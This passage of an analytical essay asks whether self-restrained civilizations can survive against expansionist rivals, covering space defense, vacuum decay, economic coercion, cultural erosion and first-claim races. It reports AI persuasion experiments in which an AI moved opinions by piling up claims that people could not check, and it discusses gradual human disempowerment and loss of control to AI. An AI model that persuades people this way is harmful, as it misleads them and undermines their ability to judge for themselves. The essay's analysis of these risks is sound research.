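These times apply only if every system already has its orders. An order sent from the center of the rival's territory would take another century to reach the edge. The holder may also see the forces gathering and have decades to prepare.

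The rival probably can't attack with everything it has, either. A territory with ten times the radius has about a thousand times the resources and a hundred times the frontier, so a rival that has to guard all of it can spend only about ten times as much as the holder on each stretch. Freitas makes the related point that a compact territory has less surface to defend for its volume. The rival will also meet other civilizations as it grows. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) models how boundaries form where expanding civilizations meet, and finds that almost any civilization visible across cosmological distances would limit the expansion of whoever sees it.

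Delay protects the holder from a sudden attack, but not from a patient rival. A civilization that lasts for millions of years can take 400 years to gather its forces, if its distant systems stay loyal for that long. It can also attack with light instead of ships. If each system fires its lasers at the right moment, all the beams arrive together, though the most distant systems would aim using the oldest information. A small holder next to a huge, united and patient rival would therefore need a cost ratio well above 1,000 to be safe.

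### How likely the defender's advantage is

Greenblatt has estimated about an 80% chance that defense mostly has the advantage in space. He reasons that anything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach in time. Whoever gets to some resources first can therefore defend them using a small fraction of them, while an attacker would have to use far more to take them. He gave this informal estimate in an online discussion, without a model behind it.

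Unknown physics could change the answer. Millidge assumes there are no wormholes and no faster-than-light travel, and says his conclusions can't be relied on if he is wrong. If an attacker could send one end of a wormhole in a small probe, its army and supplies could follow without crossing millions of light-years. Defenders could also use wormholes to reinforce any system under attack, so it isn't clear which side would gain. A restrained actor that had stopped doing research would be in the worst position, because it might first learn of the new physics when it was attacked.

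### Attacks that capture nothing

Some imaginable attacks would destroy the territory being fought over and everything around it. The most extreme is vacuum decay. The fields that make up the universe may not be in their lowest-energy state, even in empty space, much as a ball can rest in a hollow partway down a hill. If something pushed a small region into a lower state, the region would grow into a bubble that expanded at almost the speed of light. The bubble would change the laws of physics inside it and destroy everything it reached. Defenders could not stop it and would have almost no warning.

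In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 physicists how likely this is, and 20 replied. On average, they gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum could decay and, if it could, an 18.8% chance that some technology, however advanced, could reliably trigger it. On the second question, 11 of the 20 answered 0% and five answered between 90% and 100%. Several of the doubters argued that if anything could set off vacuum decay, the extreme heat of the early universe would have done so. Those who thought it could be triggered argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow.

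The essay *Destroying the universe* estimates a 25% chance that an advanced civilization could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. Greenblatt guesses around 40%, based on what well-informed people have told him. The best-understood method requires less than a kilojoule of energy, but the attacker would have to arrange an enormous number of Higgs bosons, which survive for a tiny fraction of a second, in an extremely precise pattern. Another possible method uses microscopic black holes, but making one with existing techniques would require a particle accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

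Greenblatt leaves vacuum decay out of his 80% because it gives nobody any resources. That is reasonable when asking whether an attacker can gain from conquest, but a holder would lose everything whether or not the attacker gained. An ordinary expansionist has no reason to trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy its own territory too. The danger comes from accidents, from actors who want to destroy everything, and from threats. *Vacuum Decay*, a discussion of the survey results, suggests that someone might develop the means to trigger it as a defense or to gain supremacy. A weak holder might be tempted to do so because the threat would deter almost anyone, but every other actor could make the same threat.

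The risk also grows with the number of actors. Suppose each of 100,000 independent star systems has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering vacuum decay each year. The chance that at least one does so within 10,000 years is about 63%. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* makes this argument about several kinds of disaster, including self-copying machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. It concludes that only an extremely widespread and effective government could prevent them.

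One reply to the essay points out that settlers who move apart at nearly the speed of light may escape any chain reaction behind them. Another reader thinks that defenders could stop most of these disasters, or that the disasters depend on shaky physics. That seems right for self-copying machines, which a defender can find and destroy, but the only defense against vacuum decay is to make sure that nobody ever triggers it.

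Being able to escape by moving fast also favors expanders over restrained actors. *Destroying the universe* includes a model in which settlers spread at the speed of light and each galaxy they settle may trigger vacuum decay. Most of the survivors are at the outer edge, because a bubble of decay that starts behind them never catches up. In that model, an actor that stays where it is depends on no one within reach triggering decay, however strong its own defenses are.

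### When the universe separates its galaxies

The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are moving apart faster and faster. A galaxy a billion light-years away recedes at about 7% of the speed of light, so a ship slower than that could never reach it. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) points out that the acceleration makes the necessary speed even higher.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates that, if nothing travels faster than light, less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe could ever be affected by anyone here. The limit works in both directions, so no attack launched today from the other galaxies could ever reach us, even if the weapon were a vacuum decay bubble.

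The expansion of the universe keeps reducing the number of possible attackers. In roughly 100 to 150 billion years, or about ten times the universe's present age, each group of galaxies held together by gravity will be out of reach of all the others. A holder that survived until then and controlled an entire group would be permanently safe from outsiders, even if attacking were easier than defending. A holder with only part of a group would never get this protection from its neighbors within the group. The Milky Way and Andromeda belong to the same group, so expansion will never separate the two sides in Millidge's example.

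## How a militarily secure society can still be lost

A border that no army can cross still lets in goods, loans, films and messages, because most societies want them. A restrained actor can therefore keep all its territory and still lose the way of life it was defending, and a high cost ratio does not prevent that loss. A trading partner may gain enough leverage to dictate the actor's policies, its members may leave or adopt other customs, or outsiders may change what its members want.

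### Dependence on a larger partner

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described how a large state can turn ordinary trade into power over a smaller one. Eichengreen (2026) revisits the book, which readers mostly ignored at the time. One of Hirschman's main ideas is the "influence effect," in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that its partners would suffer more than it would from any interruption.

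Suppose a small country produces 100 a year, its large neighbor produces 2,000, and trade between them is worth 10 to each. Stopping the trade would cost the small country 10% of its income and the large one 0.5%. If the large country threatens to stop trading unless it gets a concession that costs the small one 6, the small one does better to agree. If the small country could replace most of the trade with other partners, stopping it would cost only 3, and the small country would refuse. The neighbor's leverage therefore depends partly on how hard the trade is for the small country to replace.

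Dependence also tends to deepen. Imports drive less competitive farms and factories out of business, exporters adapt to one big customer, and people who earn their living from the trade press their government to keep that customer happy. After twenty years, stopping the trade might cost the small country 30 instead of 10.

Hirschman's main example was Germany, which set out in the 1930s to dominate the trade of smaller, weaker states, as an essay in American Affairs recounts. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Bulgaria joined Germany's alliance in March 1941, but trade was only one of the reasons. Germany had helped it recover land from Romania the year before, and a German army waited across the Danube. Hirschman later had second thoughts, arguing in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978) that a large country has many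 partners and gives each little attention, while a dependent country thinks about its dependence constantly and works harder to escape it.

Control of a network can provide leverage too. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) points out that global finance and communications run through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic or cut others off. In March 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries most banks' messages about international payments, disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks under European Union rules. It suspended Iranian banks again in 2018 under American pressure, although European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran. A foreign government could gain a similar hold over a country that runs its hospitals, tax office and AI systems on computers rented in that government's data centers.

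Economic coercion often fails, however. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) judged sanctions at least partly successful in about a third of 204 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape had examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Both counts mostly leave out governments that gave in before any sanctions were imposed, so they probably understate how much influence a country gains when others depend on it economically.

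China's pressure on smaller countries has had both results. *Paying a Visit* (Fuchs and Klann 2013) compared exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. Countries whose top leaders received the Dalai Lama lost exports, but only from 2002 onward, and the loss disappeared in the second year. After a Norwegian committee gave the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, China froze relations with Norway. Relations resumed in December 2016, when Norway declared it would not support actions that undermined China's "core interests".

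China had less success pressuring Lithuania. In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name. China responded by blocking Lithuanian goods and pressing international companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Only about 1% of Lithuania's exports went to China, and Lithuania kept the name. Norway belonged to NATO and was in no danger of a Chinese invasion, yet it changed what it was willing to say.

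### Losing members and customs

Suppose a community loses a net 1% of its members each year. After a century it will be 37% of its original size (0.99^100). At 2% a year, it will be 13%. These losses are easy to miss because, at 1% a year, the community is still about four-fifths of its original size after 25 years.

A community can make up for departures with births. If each couple raises c children to adulthood and a share s of them stays, the next generation is cs/2 times as large as the last:

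| Children per couple | Share who must stay to keep numbers steady | Size of the next generation if 85% stay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 2.55 times |
| 3 | 67% | 1.28 times |
| 2 | 100% | 0.85 times |
| 1.5 | Impossible without converts | 0.64 times |

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts modern technology, are close to the top row. Their families commonly have six or more children, and around 85% or more of those children join the church as adults. The Amish population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every 20 years. The Shakers, another American religious community, by contrast practiced celibacy and depended on converts and adopted children for new members. Their numbers fell from several thousand in the mid-19th century to a handful today.

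The Amish example is less encouraging for restrained actors than it looks. The Amish survive partly by expanding. At the same growth rate, they would number about 12 million after another century and need land for all of them. A community that intends to stay on fixed territory can't grow forever, so it has to keep nearly all its children or attract newcomers. The American army and courts also protect the Amish. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after eighth grade, which a less tolerant government might have refused.

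Counting members also misses changes among those who stay. A language can die out in three generations without anyone moving away, if parents speak it with their parents but not with their children. Each family may have a good reason to switch, such as better jobs for speakers of the larger language, and still regret the result.

### Changing what members want

Customs can spread without anyone arguing for them. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied the spread of a Brazilian television network whose serials mostly showed small families. Women in areas that received the channel went on to have fewer children. A neighbor whose programs had that effect on a community like the Amish would weaken that community's main defense, perhaps unintentionally.

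Deliberate persuasion has become much cheaper with AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know which kind of partner they had. The results below are in points on that scale, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated:

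| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Even after two more practice sessions against the AI that had beaten them, they trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

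The experiments suggest that AI's persuasive advantage came from the volume of information it supplied. *Artificial Influence (2023)* had instead predicted that AI might become more persuasive than people because it could choose among many drafts, never tired and had no reputation to protect. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it made only about 12 claims per conversation and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

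Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people from the first three experiments again after a median of ten months. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

One conversation is therefore unlikely to convert a society. An assistant that people consult every day might do more, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. A community may be harder to influence if its members get their views from relatives, neighbors or clergy, and easier if they confide mainly in foreign chatbots.

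### Losing control without an outside rival

Some societies might give up control to machines they chose to adopt. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. AI could remove that need even if no AI tried to seize power.

They argue that a company that replaces its staff with cheaper and better AI takes customers from one that doesn't, and that governments and individuals face similar competitive pressures. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, so if AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income and with it their influence over what the economy produces.

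The state would then need its citizens less. It now depends on them for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives it a reason to educate and listen to them. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate and wages fall from 60% of income to 10%. A general strike would then threaten 10% of its revenue instead of 60%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil states, whose governments can ignore taxpayers. If machines also replaced police and soldiers, there would be no one left who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

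Culture has had a similar safeguard. Customs that badly harmed the people who practiced them tended to disappear along with those people. If AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves, a harmful ideology would no longer need healthy human followers to survive.

Each of these changes can make the others worse. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising for more of it. A government can tax them and pay everyone an income, but citizens then depend on the government for their living. In an 80,000 Hours interview, David Duvenaud, a coauthor of the paper, imagined many citizens becoming full-time activists, because the only way to get richer would be to win their group a larger payment.

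*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can use AI to invest it. Human buyers would also still decide which culture sells. It accepts that power might become concentrated among a few people, but rates everyone losing power as about ten times less likely if AI reliably did what its developers intended. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and companies would see the danger coming and could cooperate to avoid it, and a gradual problem would leave time to respond.

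Wiblin raised the point about ownership with Duvenaud, who thought such protections were worth trying to set up. But ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it. People can also keep formal authority after losing real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king hasn't decided how to spend them for centuries. The comparison is imperfect because Parliament won much of that power through civil war and revolution.

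Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the process worse but none that slows it, and that they leave out conflict and organized resistance. People may react to what they expect AI to do long before it does it. This makes a quiet slide into powerlessness less likely, though the resistance could itself tear a society apart.

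These objections make complete human disempowerment look less likely, but they don't rule out a few people taking control of a restrained society. If ten families and their machines run everything, most of its members have lost what they were defending, even if its army keeps invaders out.

Secure borders help a little here, because military competition is one of the pressures on governments to adopt AI, and a well-defended country can adopt it more slowly. But its companies still have to compete with foreign ones. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be in the countries where people have the least control. A country that holds back too much also falls behind in technology, which eventually weakens its defenses.

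### Defenses and what they cost

**Domestic capacity.** A country can make essential goods itself or store enough to outlast a cutoff. In the trade example, reducing the cost of a stoppage from 10 to 3 lets the country refuse any demand that would cost it more than 3. Extra farms and factories that cost 1 a year are worth having if the country would otherwise make concessions worth more than that. A country can't stockpile services such as payments or computing, so it needs a working substitute. Russia, which is not a restrained actor, built a domestic system for processing card payments after 2014. When Visa and Mastercard withdrew in March 2022, Russians could still pay by card at home.

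**Selective openness.** A society that trades with several partners, none of them essential, keeps most of the benefits of trade and avoids much of the leverage a partner could have over it. A community can also be selective about technology. Many Amish districts allow a telephone in a shed but not in the house, so members can call a doctor or a customer without calls interrupting family life. This works only if the community decides together, because a household that refuses a technology everyone else uses may become isolated.

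**Trusted AI advisers.** A member's own AI could check a persuader's claims as quickly as the persuader's AI makes them. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds persuasive models can decide which positions the models argue for. An adviser that a foreign company controls could become another form of dependence, and one that the government controls may not serve the member. The community needs a model that it can inspect and run itself, even if that model is somewhat less capable.

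**Education.** Knowing about an issue gives some protection against AI persuasion. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Schools can also teach children why their community lives as it does. That understanding is more likely to last than habit alone, since children who know only the custom have no answer when someone challenges it.

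**Rules for joining and leaving.** Åland, a self-governing and demilitarized group of Finnish islands, has about 30,000 people and has kept Swedish as its main language. Newcomers generally need regional citizenship to vote in local elections or own land. To get it, they must live there for five years and speak adequate Swedish. Islanders are free to move away, but they lose regional citizenship after five years. Among the Amish, young people choose whether to be baptized, and those who leave before baptism usually avoid the shunning that can follow a later departure. Harsher penalties for leaving might keep more people in, but they would make it harder to know whether members want to stay.

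**Closure.** Cutting off foreign contact stops outside persuasion most completely, but it also sacrifices the most trade and knowledge. It may not even increase loyalty. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, compared East Germans who could watch West German television with people around Dresden, where the signal didn't reach. The viewers were more satisfied with life and with the communist government, perhaps because the entertainment made life more bearable.

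### The dilemma of closure

Some actors restrain themselves because they want time to work out what is worth doing. Closing themselves off from outside persuasion is a particular problem for them because it also shuts out arguments that could correct them. Such arguments can look like manipulation, since both come from outside and conflict with what members now believe.

Filtering does not solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 foreign messages could change members' minds, of which 900 are manipulative and 100 are sound arguments. A filter that blocks 95% of the manipulative messages and 20% of the sound ones lets through 45 manipulative messages and 80 sound ones. A stricter filter that blocks 99% of the manipulative messages and 60% of the sound ones lets through 9 and 40. Manipulative messages make up a smaller share of what the stricter filter lets through, but members lose half the sound arguments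 they would have heard under the looser one. In practice nobody could measure these rates, because they would already have to know which arguments were sound.

The danger grows with technology. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how people might one day alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief. Someone could choose to obey a religious teacher and also to keep wanting to obey. If parents could also design their children's preferences, new generations, which have often changed a society's moral views, might stop doing so. Such a society would be immune to persuasion and unable to discover its mistakes.

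Rules about how people persuade can avoid some of this, because they don't require a censor to judge the content. In the experiments, limiting AI's messages to human length and speed removed its advantage over the best human debaters while leaving it free to make any argument. Studies have not found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. A community could impose length and speed limits on the platforms it controls, although members could evade them by using foreign ones.

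Requiring a second vote after a delay is another partial answer. Sweden can amend its constitution only if parliament approves the same text twice, with a general election in between. AI's effect on opinions fell by about 85% in ten months, so a single burst of persuasion before the first vote would have much less effect on a second vote a year later. The delay would help less against a campaign that continued all year. A sound argument has the same chance at both votes, provided people remember it or hear it again.

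### Telling erosion from change that members would endorse

A society that never changed would hardly be a success either, so a judge needs some way to tell erosion from change that members would endorse. No single test is enough, but several questions help:

1. **Would members still accept the change if they knew how it came about?** People who gave up a custom after hearing false claims about it may want it back once they learn the truth. People who gave it up for good reasons can usually hear the whole history without regret.
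2. **Could they have refused at a bearable cost?** Norway's declaration of 2016 fails this test to some degree, because refusing would have prolonged China's freeze. So does staying in a community when leaving means losing one's family.
3. **Does the change last after the pressure stops?** A community can survey the same people again after a year, preferably one in which the outside campaign has ended. Lasting change isn't always endorsed, since people can get used to almost anything.
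4. **Do members reach the same view after hearing the best case on each side?** A randomly chosen assembly could spend several weekends with advocates for the old custom and the new one. If its members end up much less favorable to the change than everyone else, something other than argument probably caused it.
5. **Can they still reverse it?** Members can correct a mistaken change if they keep the skills, records and institutions they would need to go back. If those are disappearing, the community should slow the change down until it has answered the other questions.

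Anyone judging how a society has changed should consider the whole change as well as each person's part in it. Suppose 80% of parents in a small community would raise their children in its language if other families did the same, but only 20% do so because most parents expect other families to stop. Each family has chosen freely, yet most would have preferred a different result. A school that teaches in the language could help them get that result without forcing anyone to stay in the community or censoring any argument.

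## What each balance does to the argument against restraint

Suppose two actors hold one unit of resources each, and another 1,000 units lie unclaimed. The expansionist actor takes everything it profitably can, and the restrained actor takes nothing. The result depends on the offense-defense balance and on the rules for claiming what nobody owns:

| Balance | What the restrained actor ends up with | Is the selection argument right? |
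|---|---|---|
| Defense dominant throughout, and claims go to the first comer | 1 unit, or 0.1% of the total | About shares, but not about holdings |
| Defense dominant throughout, and an agreement reserves half the unclaimed units for the restrained actor | 501 units, or 50% | No |
| Defense dominant only in places that their owners have settled and built up | 1 unit, but others may take any reserve it leaves empty | About shares, and about empty claims |
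| Offense dominant | Possibly nothing | Yes, although expanding may not bring safety either |
| Different in each domain | Whatever the easiest form of attack leaves | Only if an attacker can gain through the weak domain |

The balance is the same in the first two rows, but the restrained actor ends up with about 500 times as much in the second. Strong defenses protect whatever an actor has when the claiming stops, but they don't increase it.

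### How much a restrained actor has to claim

In the first row, the expansionist finishes with 1,001 units. Suppose it spends a tenth of its output on war and the restrained actor spends a fifth on defense, as in the farming example. The expansionist then spends 500 times as much. Keeping its chance of success down to 10% takes a k of about 1,040 (with m at 3 in the contest formula). If k is smaller, the restrained actor is safe only if it claims some of the 1,000 units itself:

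| Cost ratio (k) | Units the restrained actor needs | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 511 | 51% |
| 3 | 258 | 26% |
| 5 | 173 | 17% |
| 20 | 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, guesses that k is about 5 in a war between two well-developed star systems, and might be as high as 20. If so, an actor that claims no resources is in danger even though defense has a clear advantage. It would need between a twentieth and a sixth of all resources to be safe.

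In these figures, the rival can use its whole war budget against one target, which distance would prevent for a long time. The figures also leave out allies and threats of punishment. But they suggest an actor that wants only security may have to make some claims, though far fewer than an expansionist would.

### Empty claims and dominant offense

Defense may have the advantage only where an owner has had time to build. Stone expects fights between ships that have just reached a star to strongly favor the attacker, and thinks an advanced civilization would need about 20 years to make the star defensible. A restrained actor would already have defenses at home, so most of the fighting would be over new claims. But to keep a distant reserve, it would have to settle the reserve at least enough to defend it, not just claim it.

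The same problem arises at home if the restrained actor's defenses are not ready. Suppose it needs 20 years to build them and has a 2% chance of being conquered each year. It then has a 67% chance of lasting until they are finished.

Where offense dominates, one unit is very little protection against a rival with 1,001, but matching the rival doesn't bring safety. Suppose each actor holds 501 units, both spend the same amount, and k is 0.5. Whoever attacks has an 89% chance of winning, so both have a strong reason to strike first. The selection argument is right that restraint fails here, but the actors who win the wars control the future, and they may not be the ones who expanded most. A restrained actor's best hopes are a common authority that can keep the peace, or a threat of punishment severe enough to deter an attack that would otherwise succeed.

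### One weak domain

Most real actors face a different balance in each domain. Suppose that each year a country has a 0.01% chance of losing everything to an invasion and a 0.5% chance of losing everything to an engineered disease. Over a century, it has a 40% chance of losing everything. Eliminating the risk of invasion would lower that only to 39%, so the country should spend its next dollar on masks and clean air.

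Weakness in a domain always endangers the holder, but it supports the selection argument only if someone gains from exploiting it, as when a network attack opens the way for troops.

### Why strong defense can sharpen the race

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by William MacAskill, describes a drawback of strong defense. If nobody can take a star system from its owner, the first distribution could last indefinitely. Owners could still sell systems or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first.

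Strong defenses make arriving first more valuable. Suppose a claim produces one unit of income a year. If the owner has a 10% chance of losing it each year, the owner can expect about ten units in all. If better defenses cut that chance to 0.1%, the owner can expect about 1,000, so the claim is worth 100 times as much to an owner that cares equally about every year. Weak defenses also cause races, since early claims provide resources for conquering later ones, but a slow starter can still hope to take some claims later.

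If claims are permanent, small differences can decide who gets nearly everything. Suppose a careful actor launches its ships a year before a neighbor whose ships are 1% faster. The careful actor arrives first everywhere within about a century's travel, but the neighbor reaches everything farther away first and keeps it.

How actors divide the unclaimed resources therefore matters a lot. MacAskill considers three methods. If whoever reaches resources first keeps them, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins will keep their power. An auction would favor whoever is richest at the time. A division based on some principle would avoid both problems, but a mistake in the principle could be permanent.

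The division could also come soon. MacAskill thinks that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) begins within ten years.

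A reader of that summary asked whether natural selection would continue among long-lasting institutions with conflicting values. If nobody can take anything by force, selection through conquest would stop, and selection through growth would slow sharply once everything had been claimed. If defense has an advantage but conquest is still possible, the reader's worry seems justified, because owners that spent more on war could gradually take over the others.

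### When the outcome is settled

Stone describes three stages at which one actor could take control of the long-term future. On Earth, it might do so with the most powerful AI or with self-copying machines. In the solar system, it might use a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If nobody has won by then, the competition moves to the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the Earth stage will determine about 70% of the outcome, the solar system stage about 30%, and the galactic stage almost nothing.

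A Dyson swarm could give the first builder a large lead because its collectors power the mining that supplies material for more collectors. In a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, builders obtain 99% of the material in the last four of 31 years. In Stone's version, the first array of collectors grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival that started four years after a $500 million project would have to invest $40 billion to catch up.

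The leader could also put its collectors between the Sun and everyone else's. In principle, it could dim the sunlight that reaches a restrained actor's territory without crossing that actor's border. An actor that depends on something from outside its territory also has to protect its access to it.

Replies to Stone question the timing. One suggests that Earth's economy has so much room to grow that a leader could become unbeatable before anyone builds a swarm. Another points out that rivals with the same technology would all start growing at once, since a year's delay would be disastrous. A simultaneous start would make a large lead less likely but also put more pressure on any actor that chose to wait.

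If Stone is roughly right, actors will settle most of the contest near Earth within decades. Defenses between stars would then come too late to affect who wins and would mainly protect the winner. A restrained actor couldn't rely on them for protection from a rival that already controls the Sun.

MacAskill adds that even a short period of security can become permanent. A government that is safe for ten years can use that time to make itself safe for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. He is mainly worried about people entrenching their power, but a restrained actor could extend its security in the same way if it keeps improving its defenses.

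### Expanding first and choosing later

Assadi credits Shulman and Christiano with the reply that an actor can expand first and pursue other purposes once it is safe. The reply dates to a 2012 post by Shulman, and Christiano developed it in 2013.

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, gives two reasons for optimism. People who want good lives for themselves may bargain and create a world that is good to live in, or some people may have altruistic values and use their influence to act on them. Altruists who mainly want the distant future to go well give up less by putting off consumption than self-interested people do.

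A patient actor can't divert much of its output from growth before the race ends without falling behind. Suppose both actors in the example compete for the 1,000 units, and each grows in proportion to the share of its output that it reinvests. If the patient actor reinvests everything, as its rival does, it ends up with half the total. If it spends 10% of its output on its own purposes, it ends up with 34%, and if it spends half, 3%.

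It also depends on there being a safe time to stop. When defense is strong, an actor can turn to other things without losing what it has claimed. If defense never gains the advantage, that time may never come. Assadi notes that people might have to give up consumption now for benefits very far in the future, and doubts that anyone can be sure they will. Their goals might also change while they wait. If each generation has a 5% chance of abandoning the original plan, the plan has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 generations.

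*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) takes a more general approach. The assumption is that actors with good long-term aims can adapt any rival's plan into a plan for gaining influence, and decide later how to use that influence. An actor that wants a universe full of happiness would behave in much the same way, until the end, as one that wants a universe full of paperclips. Christiano asked whether people could use AI to compete with AI systems that had other goals, and he looked for ways the assumption could fail. One critic replied that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand.

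In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) says that many physical, biological and social systems develop Darwinian competition, often alongside a trend toward cooperation. He thinks it is unclear whether competition or a unified government will determine the future. If competition does, patience may not be enough, because selection favors actors that never stop expanding over those that plan to stop later. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, doubts that people who share our values will gain disproportionate influence, even without fanatics to compete with, and adds that they might fail to make the future go well even with that influence.

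A more basic limitation is that the argument helps only actors willing to claim resources and then use them differently. A community that believes it should leave empty land alone would have to give up that belief to follow the advice.

### Rivals that gain from having fewer scruples

Copying a rival's strategy works less well against the locust-like values Carlsmith describes in "Can goodness compete?", because an actor that wants a galaxy for something else loses that use if it burns the galaxy's resources to expand faster.

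Coordination fails for a related reason with an actor that values burning resources for its own sake. Carlsmith compares cooperating with such an actor to cooperating with a leopard. Suppose that racing burns 200 of the 1,000 units. Two actors that want to use the units can agree to slow down and divide the 200 they save. An actor that values the burning itself gains nothing from this agreement, and if it also likes building weapons for their own sake, it has no reason to accept limits on those either.

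He lists several other disadvantages that good values might carry:

- An actor may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny that the actor won't accept.
- It may have to protect fragile human bodies.
- It may spend resources on keeping its values from drifting, while its rivals don't care what they turn into.
- Other values may be easier to persuade people of.
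- A rival that doesn't stop to think may move sooner, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards.

Strong defense helps with some of these problems more than others. An honest actor with fragile members can survive behind a good enough border, but a border doesn't keep out persuasive ideas. An actor that wants to reflect before claiming a star still loses the race for unclaimed resources, and strong defense makes that loss permanent by protecting whoever claimed them first.

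Carlsmith concedes that he chose the rival to make the problem hard. Almost any set of values will be at a disadvantage against some other imaginable set, which may never appear. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land. Even a world of locust-like actors might contain some things of value, because building spaceships takes intelligence, and perhaps every sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious. He still thinks unrestricted competition could be very bad.

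Greenblatt gave a more optimistic reply. He reasoned that if there is an 80% chance that defense has the advantage in space, doing nothing about locust-like actors would reduce the future's expected value by perhaps 20%. This estimate holds only if they do little harm wherever defense has the advantage. If they won half the unclaimed resources in those cases by getting there first, the expected loss would be 60%. The average also offers limited reassurance to a single restrained actor, which on these odds has a 20% chance of facing an enemy it may be unable to stop. Greenblatt recommends serious precautions until people know whether defense has the advantage.

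### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi uses the three ways of avoiding an evolutionary future to calculate a minimum probability that one will happen:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Suppose these probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Their product is 0.245, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least about one in four. These numbers are only illustrative, and Assadi does not endorse any particular estimate. The result also assumes that people neither go extinct nor lose control to AI first. If there is a 20% chance of either, the figure falls to 0.196.

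The last two probabilities must be conditional. Strong defense makes world conquest harder, so the absence of a world government is evidence that defense is strong. Suppose there is an even chance of a strong defensive advantage, and the chance of no world government is 0.9 with that advantage and 0.5 without it. The overall chance of no world government is still 0.7, but if no world government forms, the chance of no defensive advantage drops from 0.5 to 0.36. If coordination is equally likely either way, the bound falls from 0.245 to 0.175.

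A more serious question is whether an evolutionary future really is inevitable if all three conditions fail. Assadi derives the bound for people who accept that it is, but there are at least three ways it might not be:

- Competition may reward what people want, as markets sometimes do.
- If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, competition may not favor any particular values.
- Technology may keep changing too fast for the most competitive practices to take over. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although this seems to put them at a disadvantage. He expects such freedom to shrink if technological change slows.

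If these possibilities reduce the chance of an evolutionary future to 70% when all three conditions fail, the minimum falls from 0.245 to 0.17.

The probability could also be higher than 0.245, because meeting one of the conditions does not guarantee that an evolutionary future is avoided. A world government might never use its power. A strong defensive advantage might let each owner ignore its neighbors while the fastest expanders take nearly all the stars. If there is a 20% chance of an evolutionary future when at least one condition holds, the probability rises to 0.32.

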